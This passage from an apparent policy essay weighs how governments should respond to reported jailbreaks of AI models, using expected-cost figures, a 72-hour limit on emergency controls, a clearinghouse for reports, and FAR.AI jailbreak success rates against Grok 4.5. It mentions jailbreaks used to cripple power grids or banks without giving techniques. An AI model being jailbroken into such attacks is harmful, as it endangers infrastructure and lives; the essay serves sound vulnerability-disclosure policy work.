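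Some invented figures show why a mild measure is often the best start. Suppose a serious jailbreak would cause $100 million of damage a day, and p is the probability that the report is right. Taking the model offline prevents all the damage but costs $5 million a day. Blocking the risky tasks prevents 80% of it and costs $0.5 million a day. The expected daily costs, in millions of dollars, are:

- no action: 100p
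- blocking the risky tasks: 0.5 + 20p
- taking the model offline: 5

Blocking the tasks is cheapest when the probability p is between about 0.6% and 22.5%. Above that range, taking the model offline is cheaper. Trying to reproduce the finding can quickly make p much higher or lower, so officials should have this done before they choose the most expensive measure. The real figures would be very uncertain, and an attack on hospitals could kill people as well as cause financial losses, which would justify acting at a lower probability.

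Anthropic has promised to start preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, and to have a team monitor key reporting channels around the clock. But the promise takes effect only once someone has confirmed the severity, so it doesn't cover the first hours before that.

If the 72-hour limit had applied to the directive of June 12, the controls would have lapsed on the evening of Monday, June 15, unless the government had reproduced the jailbreak and shown why a milder measure was not enough. The government might have reproduced the jailbreak, since Anthropic later accepted that the technique worked. Showing that a milder measure was not enough would have been much harder if other models really could do the same work.

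### Objections to stricter rules

The most serious objection is that attackers can act while the checks are under way. Provisional measures address much of this, because officials can restrict access to the model during the checks. A fair comparison on hard tasks could take weeks, so officials would sometimes have to extend a restriction before the comparison was complete, and they should then say what is missing. The lack of an agreed procedure did not save time in June either, since the suspension lasted 18 days.

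Under these requirements, companies with a stake in the outcome could still test models and report flaws, but someone else would have to confirm a finding before a government acts on it for long. This addresses another objection, that such companies find the most flaws, so rules favouring independent testers would leave more of them undiscovered. Skill does matter. In FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5, 385 of 500 attacks that experts had helped to design were universal jailbreaks, compared with 63 of 1,000 assembled at random. Large technology companies employ many such experts and often get early access to models.

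Strict rules might also deter people from reporting. A company in Amazon's position may not want to list its business ties, and a hobbyist may not have time to write a long report. Most of the burden should therefore fall on the officials who make the decision. A clearinghouse could accept a rough note from anyone and help turn it into a proper report. It could keep a company's declaration of interests confidential, and rely entirely on reproducing the finding if the finder wanted to stay anonymous.

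Today researchers are more likely to be put off by other problems that Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to, such as broad confidentiality agreements, the risk of breaking a developer's usage rules, and reports that nobody answers. Tying rewards to severity scales could add another problem. On Anthropic's scale, a technique can score higher for discoverability once it is public, so a researcher who kept it secret might earn less than one who posted it online. A clearinghouse could avoid this by basing the reward on the other three scores.
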